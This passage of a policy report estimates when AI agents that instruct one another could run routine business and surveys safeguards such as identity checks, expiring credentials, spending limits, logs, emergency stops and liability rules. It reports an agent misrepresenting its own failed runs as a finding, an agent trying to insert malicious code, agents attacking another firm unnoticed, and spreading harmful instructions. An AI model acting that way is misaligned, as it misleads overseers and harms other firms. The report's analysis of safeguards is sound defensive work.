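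| Agents that instruct other agents inside one firm | Established in coding tools and rare by design elsewhere in mid-2026; no count exists | Reid and colleagues | Informed but based on a small number of consultations |
| Agents that take instructions from another firm's agents | No count exists; 1,578 public servers offered payment tools in February 2026 | Stein | Very weak, because a payment tool shows what an agent could do and need not involve another agent |

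## How soon could such agents operate across the economy?

Five conditions would have to hold before agents could do routine business in most sectors without human approval and on one another's instructions. Agents would need to handle long tasks, be reliable enough for people to leave them unchecked, cost less than the alternative, and have ways to identify and pay one another. Firms, insurers and regulators would also have to accept them. Progress is fastest on the first condition, but agents couldn't operate this widely until the last one is met, so a forecast based only on what models can do will probably be too early.

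### How long a task agents can do

The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon". METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length it completes 80% of the time. Horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much sooner. The figure also doesn't mean that the model can safely run unattended for 12 hours.

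Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, she predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, decided that her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had just expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

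METR published another update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in the earlier plot at four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but again on tasks with verifiable results.

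The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Extending the trend to much longer tasks is also risky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily more difficult after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

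### Why a horizon says little about unchecked work

An agent with an 80% horizon of one day still fails one in five day-long tasks, and nobody knows which ones failed unless someone checks the work. The chance of failure also grows with each agent in a delegation chain. If each of the retailer's three agents succeeds 80% of the time and any one failure spoils the purchase, the purchase succeeds about 51% of the time (0.8³). To raise that to 99%, each agent would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

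At success rates like that, horizons shrink dramatically. A simple curve of the kind METR fits to its results is

odds of success = (H / t)^β

where H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is one hour, which is roughly where Opus 4.6 stood. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β = ln 4 / ln 12 ≈ 0.558. Success at 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the curve then gives a task of about 11 seconds.

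The 11-second figure is unreliable because it lies so far from the data behind the curve. An agent can surely read an invoice correctly, even though that takes a person longer. The success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. An agent with an 80% rate might always succeed at four kinds of task and always fail at the fifth, in which case a firm could learn which four to delegate. Or it might fail at random, which is much harder to manage. Reid and colleagues draw this distinction between capability (succeeding under given conditions) and reliability (succeeding consistently across repeated trials), and argue that reliability matters more in many settings.

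How reliable an unchecked agent has to be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a clerk costs $5 per order and gets 1% of orders wrong, while an agent costs $0.50. The agent is worth using unchecked when

(agent's error rate − clerk's error rate) × cost of a mistake < $5 − $0.50

| Cost of a mistake | Highest error rate at which the agent is worth using |
|---|---|
| $100 | 5.5% |
| $1,000 | 1.45% |
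| $10,000 | 1.045% |

An agent can make five times as many mistakes as the clerk and still save money if each mistake costs little, but when mistakes are expensive, its error rate has to be almost as low as the clerk's. Unsupervised agents should therefore spread first through small, reversible transactions, and firms can start using them long before they are good enough for large contracts. This calculation doesn't account for the rare day when all the agents fail together.

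### What happens when agents do real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents do in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents, working without help, completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models), so the 46% figure alone is a poor guide to which jobs to give them.

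Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to dispute the horizon charts. From a general index of AI ability, he reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. He derives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and about 9 minutes for Google, so the reconstructed horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When he instead uses the horizon that the index predicts for each company's own models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He discusses three objections: the index may not be the right one, some internal tasks may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Impossible tasks could matter a good deal, because if one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to score 80%.

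Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own employees' tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded their work by hand as it would a colleague's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none met the standard for employees on any task, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

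In an earlier round, published in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led by meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. That score overstates how close the models were to automating the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every output would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test, and a person had to notice the mistake. But Epoch had already dropped basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got them right first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Purchase orders are probably more like basic charts than research plans. If so, firms could go from checking every order to checking hardly any within one or two generations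 of models.

Faster work doesn't always produce more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review was the bottleneck that absorbed the gains. This slows adoption for now, but it also gives firms a reason to drop the review, because doing so would bring the remaining savings.

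Newer models can speed up the work of people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and a person directed the work throughout, so it didn't test whether the model could have done the work without that direction.

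### Cost, payment and permission

The most capable agents are expensive. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. But prices for a given level of ability are falling. Artificial Analysis found in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon performed in line with Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Routine tasks such as restocking soap also don't need the best model. The cost of having a person check the agent's work is harder to reduce, and may exceed the agent's whole fee.

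Cost may also determine where agents spread. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel, who sell analysis of the AI industry, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where the best models bring high returns, such as chip design, finance and software, rather than from the economy at large. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Their prediction is about revenue, so cheap agents could still be common in sectors that bring AI companies little money.

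Agents that deal with unfamiliar parties also need to establish who is responsible for the other party and to handle payment. Tools for both exist, and developers are publishing more, but Reid and colleagues list agreed standards for agent identity among the things still missing. Until most suppliers use the same standards, people will have to do some setup for each new trading partner.

Reid and colleagues think that the main barrier to safe operation across organisations is increasingly "governance readiness", meaning whether a firm's controls can keep pace with what its agents do together. In software, companies are already relaxing requirements for human approval. Elsewhere they have mostly kept agents on narrow tasks, and nothing suggests that they will all reduce human oversight at the same time.

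Insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, but losses recorded with one model may be a poor guide to losses with the next. An insurer that covers a thousand retailers whose agents share a model could also face a thousand claims on the same day. It might exclude such losses or require human approval above a certain sum, and either would limit agents' use in larger transactions. Regulators can also slow the spread of agents by requiring approval, or speed it up by settling who pays when an agent makes a bad deal.

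### What the forecasts ask

Most published forecasts predict what AI will be able to do, not how firms will use it. The best known is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. Its later revisions include *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events). OpenAI set itself a target in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026).

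| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI automates all coding, then develops into superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Hadfield and Koh, September 2025 | Agents that do complex, long tasks with little direct oversight work across the economy | "In the coming decade" (they say it "may" happen) |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
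| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI exists which, among other things, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens before 2100 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

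The *AI 2027* team has both lengthened and shortened its forecasts. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the team's scenario. At that pace, the scenario's final stage would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any would.

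The forecasters made their largest revision in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, by the end of 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. To their credit, they published their revisions and warned that they wrote this one quickly and may have made modelling errors. But the biggest reason for the change was a single report, which METR published with heavy redactions and which allowed for a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam looks at data from OpenAI and Google and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

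The panel's medians of 2050 and 2047 may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but were also too slow, and leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's models came out. But Todd scored near-term predictions, and people who misjudge next year's benchmarks may be better at judging how long institutions take to change. According to Aigazine, a website that summarises the panel's findings, experts on the panel also expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. Such assistance normally leaves a person in charge.

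None of these forecasts estimates how much business agents will do with other agents. Hadfield and Koh come closest, but they describe a possibility for economists to study and don't say how likely it is. Careful forecasts of agent-to-agent business seem to be scarce, perhaps because nobody publishes the statistics that would show whether they were right.

The other forecasts give only a rough idea of when such agents could operate across the economy. A purchasing agent doesn't have to outperform top professionals in every occupation, so economy-wide deployment could arrive decades before the panel's milestone. It could also come years after the November forecast's milestone, because most offices may not have changed how they operate by the time AI can do all office work.

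### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this delay will last decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but adoption is only as fast as changes in people, organisations and laws. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers.

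They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms there learn what goes wrong only by gradually using a system in the field. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was unsurprised by METR's finding in November that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

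However, electricity may be a misleading precedent. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas firms can access agents over the internet and have them use existing email and ordering systems. Agents can also do some of the adapting, for example by writing the software that connects two databases. AI use has also spread quickly by historical standards, even if most of it is shallow.

The slow view is more convincing for agents that deal with other firms' agents, because both sides have to adopt them. If a share s of firms uses such agents and firms trade with one another at random, only s² of deals have an agent on each side. That is 1% of deals when 10% of firms have adopted, and 25% when half have. Large buyers could speed up adoption by requiring all their suppliers to use compatible agents, as big retailers did with earlier electronic ordering systems.

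### A worked illustration of adoption

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. One simple version assumes that the odds of use (users divided by non-users) double at regular intervals. If a share s₀ of transactions goes through such agents today and the odds double every d years, the time to reach a share s is

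d × log₂ { [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] }

Suppose, for illustration, that unsupervised agents taking instructions from other agents handle 1% of routine transactions today. The odds that such an agent handles a given transaction are then 1 to 99. At a 10% share, the odds would be 1 to 9, which is 11 times today's odds. At a 50% share, they would be even, which is 99 times today's odds.

| Odds double every | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
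|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Year | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Two years | 6.9 | 13.3 |

With yearly doubling from December 2026, agents would handle 10% of transactions by mid-2030 and half by the middle of 2033.

British and German figures imply that the odds of a firm using any kind of AI have been doubling about every 16 months. At that pace, the share in the illustration would reach 10% in 4.6 years and 50% in 8.8. Giving agents authority to make commitments for the firm is a bigger step than giving staff a chatbot, which suggests a slower pace. But use of individual AI products has often grown much faster than AI use as a whole.

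The starting share matters as much as the pace. Nobody has measured it, and 1% could easily be too high. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share means about 3.3 more doublings to reach the same level. With yearly doubling, agents starting at 0.1% would reach 10% in 6.8 years and 50% in about ten. Starting at 0.01%, they would reach 10% in roughly ten years and 50% in roughly thirteen. Even an average of 10% might not meet the test of economy-wide deployment, since three sectors could rely heavily on agents while many others barely use them.

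### What could break the curve

Investors became much less enthusiastic about AI in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and slower construction of data centres. A month earlier, AI Forecast Ledger relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

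A long slump would slow the training of new models and might end the investor subsidies that now keep prices low. It wouldn't take away existing models, including those with openly available weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run. Internet use kept growing after technology shares collapsed in 2000. A recession could even lead firms to adopt agents to save on wages. Falling share prices seem more likely to delay the spread of agents by a few years than to stop it.

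A serious accident could slow adoption more. If agents at several large firms placed ruinous orders on the same day, insurers might withdraw cover within weeks, and even firms whose agents had made no errors would have to restore human approval. Adoption could also level off early. Some transactions will probably always involve people because the law requires it or customers want it, and if those make up 60% of the total, the agents' share can never exceed 40%.

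Progress could also speed up. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, models will improve much faster than they have so far, and agents might become reliable enough for most routine work within a couple of years. Trust, contracts and insurance would then be the main limits on adoption, and competition would push every firm to adopt agents before these were in place.

### Do the risks need an economy-wide scale?

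Many of the dangers depend much more on how tightly agents connect with one another than on how much of the economy they handle. One example is R, the number that describes how a harmful instruction spreads. The earlier calculation, R = 8 × 0.05 × 5 = 2, assumed that all eight daily contacts were agents that could catch the instruction.

Suppose agents handle 5% of all transactions. If they are spread evenly across the economy, only 0.4 of those eight daily contacts are with other agents, so R is 0.4 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.1 and the instruction dies out almost at once. If the same 5% is concentrated in one sector whose firms deal mainly with one another, all eight contacts can be with other agents, and R is again 2, which is high enough for an outbreak. The concentration that Kan and colleagues predict would therefore delay economy-wide deployment but make outbreaks possible sooner.

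| Failure | Smallest scale at which it could do serious harm |
|---|---|
| Prices stay high without an agreement | Two or three sellers in one local market |
| A harmful instruction spreads | A group of agents in frequent contact |
| Many agents fail at once | One sector whose firms share a model |
| Agents set off a market crash | One market whose prices other markets follow |
| People permanently lose control to automated institutions | Much of the economy, and probably the state |

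Early trouble is most likely in the software supply chain. Coding agents already create subagents and often run without approval, and programs depend on shared components that thousands of firms install automatically. In AISI's test, an agent tried to add malicious code to one such public project, but a human maintainer rejected it. If another agent had been reviewing contributions, the outcome would have depended on whether that agent was harder to persuade. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version once they find a fault, but they can't undo any data theft it has already allowed.

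Finance connects firms just as tightly. The 2010 flash crash began with a single selling program when traders were already nervous, and most of the economy used no such software at the time. Exchanges have since added automatic trading pauses, and banks face closer supervision than software projects, so finance is better protected against agents that trade on an exchange. The pauses don't apply to agents that approve loans or move money between companies.

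The date of economy-wide deployment matters for the dangers in the last row of the table, unlike the others. Christiano's, Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios all require people to depend on automated systems so widely that they can no longer do without them. If one sector fails while the rest of the economy still works, it can get help from outside. People have perhaps until the 2030s to put safeguards against these scenarios in place, but software firms already run agents under the conditions that the smaller-scale failures require.

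## Which safeguards would be needed, and which exist?

Suppose the retailer's ordering subagent is about to buy $18,000 worth of cleaning products from a supplier it found on the open web. Better training would make the subagent less likely to choose badly, but it wouldn't reveal who runs the supplier's agent or recover the money if the goods never came. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents also need shared systems to show who is responsible for an agent, shape how agents deal with one another, and remedy harm. They compare these systems to the traffic lights and roundabouts that countries build in addition to training drivers.

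Some safeguards help a firm even if no other firm adopts them, such as a retailer's ability to undo its own agents' actions. A digital identity is of little use until trading partners recognise it, which makes it harder to introduce. Yet Reid and colleagues class identity and logging as foundations for other controls.

### Finding out who is on the other side

Before the subagent commits any money, it needs to verify whose agent made the offer. The usual method is a digital signature. The supplier gives its sales agent a secret key and publishes a matching public key in a register. The agent signs its offer with the secret key. The retailer's software checks the signature against the public key and looks up which company the key belongs to. A valid signature means someone with the secret key sent the offer and nobody altered it on the way.

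Chan and colleagues call the link between an agent and a person or company "identity binding", and compare it to a licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the supplier's details and release them only for legal action, so the link need not be public. The link could also help prove that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular firm.

A verified identity stops an impostor from posing as a known supplier and makes it harder for one fraudster to pose as fifty sellers. It doesn't show that the price is fair or that the agent is competent, and thieves can steal keys. Mao and colleagues found that verification can also make an orchestrator too trusting.

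Each firm has to give its own agents identities. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, advises firms in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to make each identity unique and tie it to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Tying it to another agent helps only if that agent's identity can eventually be traced to a person. Companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba already sell identity systems for agents within a single firm.

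Far fewer safeguards exist between firms. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that dealings between agents had nothing comparable to the way people log in to a bank. The US standards agency, NIST, was still asking basic questions in its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible answers.

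### Could identity checks shut people out?

An identity system that lets a website recognise agents also lets it block them. Pattison and colleagues warn that platforms could keep out agents that work for users and push people towards the platforms' own. A shopping site, for example, might prefer an agent that never looks at rival shops. They see a preliminary ruling in Amazon's case against the AI search company Perplexity as a sign of an emerging standard that requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's.

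Platforms have reasons to be concerned about agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Limiting traffic would solve that problem without banning agents. Pattison and colleagues also propose that an agent should be able to show that somebody has authorised it, without saying who, wherever a person could browse anonymously.

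Asking agents for more identification as the stakes rise would be sensible. An agent comparing soap prices could stay anonymous, while one placing an $18,000 order should name a company that will pay. This would still give power to whoever runs the register, because a small supplier couldn't sell without being listed. On 29 June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a bill on agents' access to platforms, but the draft has no legal force.

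### Credentials that limit and expire

Along with an identity that shows who it works for, an agent can carry a credential that specifies what it may do. The ordering subagent's credential might allow one order, with one named supplier, for up to $18,000, before 6 p.m. that day. A payment system that checks the credential can refuse any payment outside those limits. A firm would use such checks to enforce the rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it has.

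IMDA advises that credentials should normally be non-transferable. The sourcing subagent would therefore request a new, narrower credential for the ordering subagent instead of lending its own, and the system would record the grant.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without such a limit. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken every action. With the narrow credential described above, the attacker could have misused at most one order.

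A credential doesn't prevent an agent from making a bad decision within the credential's limits. A short expiry time can also interrupt a job, for example after the agent has paid for an order but before it has sent delivery instructions.

The firm and the makers of its software must both provide this safeguard, and parts of it already exist. The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth 2.1, an established authorisation standard. But IMDA notes that current systems mostly have fixed permissions and are built for a single user. They work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions, or when subagents create further subagents.

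### Limits on money and speed

A spending limit caps the total loss, while a rate limit slows the loss down so that someone has time to notice. Together they give

most an agent can spend ≤ the smaller of B and r × t

where B is its budget, r is the most it can spend per hour, and t is the number of hours until someone stops it or its credential expires. If the sourcing subagent has a budget of $20,000, a limit of $3,000 an hour and a four-hour credential, a fault can cost at most $12,000. If someone stops it after an hour, the most it can have spent is $3,000. As with budgets, the firm also needs a limit on all its subagents together.

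Banks and payment systems have long enforced limits like these, and a firm can apply them without anyone else's cooperation. The limits don't cover harm that has no set price, such as the leak of a customer list.

Limits can also trigger human review. IMDA suggests requiring approval for irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. In its case study, Dayos, a company that sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent has no role in the riskiest 10%. This is the company's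 account of its own product, but the method would transfer easily to purchasing.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This would add little protection if the agents all ran on the same model.

### Records that reconstruct the order

Logs can help the retailer find out how its agents committed it to a year's supply of soap. A useful entry records which agent acted, under which credential, on whose instruction and with what result. If every entry also includes the order number, an investigator can trace the order from the subagent that placed it back to the manager.

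The log must also record where information came from in order to show the supplier's part in the decision. IMDA recommends a related method called taint tracing, in which a firm maps every route that untrusted data could take through its system. A map of the retailer's system would show that a supplier's message can reach the ordering subagent as an instruction. The retailer could then require a person to confirm any new commitment that arrives by that route.

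Logs mostly help after the damage is done, and only if they haven't been tampered with. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises firms to keep agents from writing to the logs and to require human approval before any are deleted. It also recommends keeping one combined log of all exchanges between agents, but acknowledges that long chains of exchanges produce huge, repetitive records that make it hard to find what matters.

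A firm can do all this for its own agents today. But it can't read the supplier's or the shipping firm's logs, so the three companies would have to agree in advance to use the same order number and share records after a dispute. Even with complete records, they won't be able to trace a failure to one part when no single part was at fault.

### Stopping agents in one firm and in several

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and give the order. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert for days while agents attacked another company.

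OpenAI can do this because it runs the jobs itself and needs nobody's permission. The retailer can likewise cut off its own agents, but it can only ask the supplier to stop the sales agent, and the supplier has to ask the shipping firm to stop its agent. If each company takes 30 minutes to verify the request and find someone with the authority to act, the shipping firm's agent keeps working for an hour, about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's 35 seconds. By then it may have sent the lorry, which would keep going even after the agent was stopped.

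The companies also have good reasons not to obey a stop request immediately. An attacker could forge one to shut down a competitor, and a buyer could send one to escape a deal it regretted. An emergency stop between firms would therefore need a way to verify who sent the request, an agreed list of who may send one, and rules for orders already in progress.

Expiring credentials are a partial solution. If the retailer's agents need a new credential every ten minutes, the retailer can stop them by not issuing new ones, even if it has lost contact with some of the agents. The sales agent would carry on, because it works under the supplier's authority.

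### Undoing the order

Chan and colleagues include "rollbacks", ways to void or reverse an agent's actions, among the tools that help even when few others use them. The retailer could hold every order for half an hour before sending it, and cancel it for free during that time. Once the supplier has accepted the order, whether the retailer can cancel depends on the contract. A marketplace could hold the payment until the goods arrive, which protects against a seller who never delivers but not against a year-long commitment.

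Responsibility for actions that can't be undone should be clear beforehand. In their paper on delegation, Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" before irreversible tasks. This could mean that a chain of agents stops until a named firm accepts responsibility for the next step. They also want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous, because otherwise each agent in a long chain passes a mistake to the next without checking it.

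### Who pays when several firms' agents cause one loss?

Agents are not legal persons, so losses fall on people and companies. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two firms' electronic agents can make a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A firm therefore can't normally escape a contract by saying that no human approved it, and it can't easily blame its software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

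Responsibility for a loss is harder to divide when several agents contribute to it. Suppose the sales agent asks the shipping firm's agent to collect the cleaning products but leaves out a warning that they must not freeze. The shipping agent sees a forecast of frost and still books an unheated lorry. The retailer's agent then tells the driver to leave the pallets outside overnight. The products freeze, and the retailer loses $18,000 in goods and pays $2,000 to dispose of them.

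Assume that ordinary fault rules apply and a court holds the supplier 50% responsible, the shipping firm 30% and the retailer 20%.

| Situation | Supplier pays | Shipping firm pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms can pay | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Nobody can find the shipping firm, and each firm owes only its own share | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Nobody can find the shipping firm, and either firm can owe the full $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
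| A valid limit caps the shipping firm's liability at $2,000, and each firm owes only its own share | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

English law generally allows the retailer to collect the full $16,000 from either firm, which can then claim a contribution from the other. American states are divided, and a few bar negligence claims if the claimant was partly at fault. Special rules often limit what freight carriers owe. The sales contract may also override the percentages, for example by making the supplier responsible for the goods until delivery. The retailer may have no contract with the shipping firm.

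In the second row of the table, a missing identity costs the retailer $6,000. Missing logs could cost it more, since the court would need evidence that the shipping agent had seen the forecast.

The European Union's new product liability rules will help consumers more than the retailer. They treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate only individuals, and they exclude damage to property used solely for business.

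An insurer could pay the retailer quickly, then try to recover the money from the other firms. If one order in 500 led to a $20,000 loss, cover would cost at least $40 per order. Nobody has good figures for how often such losses occur. An insurer that accepted responsibility for an agent would also need a verified link to it, and Chan and colleagues found no established way to provide one.

### A duty of loyalty

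Even if all of these safeguards worked, the purchasing agent could secretly favour suppliers that paid its developer a commission. The retailer would pay too much despite seeing a verified supplier, a valid credential and a complete log.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants should owe users the same duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that a trustee or financial adviser owes a client. The duty of loyalty would prevent developers from putting revenue ahead of users' interests when designing an assistant. The duties would be the same for every assistant that met a certain threshold, though a companion would require more care and candour than a productivity tool. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that these duties exist because one party depends on expertise it can't check, and that courts can impose substantial penalties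 on people who breach them.

Human agents already owe duties of loyalty, care and obedience under agency law, as Pattison and colleagues note, but software can't be sued for breaching them. Legislators or courts would have to extend these duties to AI developers, and for now this is mainly a proposal. The argument for extending them fits a consumer better than a large retailer, which can negotiate its own contract and test several products. The duties also wouldn't resolve conflicts between firms, because a supplier's sales agent would owe its loyalty to the supplier.

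### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, in a paper on agent markets, suggest containing failures by separating the agents' economy from the human one. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of markets where agents trade, and "permeability" to mean how much events inside and outside it affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless, but a partly sealed one might stop a crash among agents from spreading to everyone else.

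One way to do this is to give agents their own currency. The retailer might convert $50,000 into credits, which its agents could use to bid for delivery slots or computing time. If the market collapsed, the retailer would lose no more than its credits. Human overseers could monitor exchanges between credits and ordinary money, and slow them in an emergency.

Having agents trade in credits kept separate from dollars would work better for delivery slots than for soap, because a mistaken order for soap still fills a real warehouse. A panic could also start at the exchange points if everyone tried to cash in their credits at once, as in a bank run. A single firm can't create the separation, since its competitors could keep trading in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate action, a large agent economy, highly permeable to the human one, will emerge by accident.

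### What governments have done

Official action so far consists mostly of advice, and the binding rules were not written with chains of agents in mind.

| Action | Dates | Legal force | Does it address instructions between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Launched 22 January 2026; version 1.5 published 20 May and updated 5 June | Advice | Partly. It covers delegated authority but describes chains of subagents as a gap |
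| NIST's work on agent identity | Concept paper in February 2026 | Voluntary | Not yet. It has asked questions but set no rules |
| Five Eyes guidance | 1 May 2026 | Advice | Yes. It covers authentication, logs and records of who granted what |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary commitments | Not in the deadlines announced so far |
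| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Binding | Not specifically |

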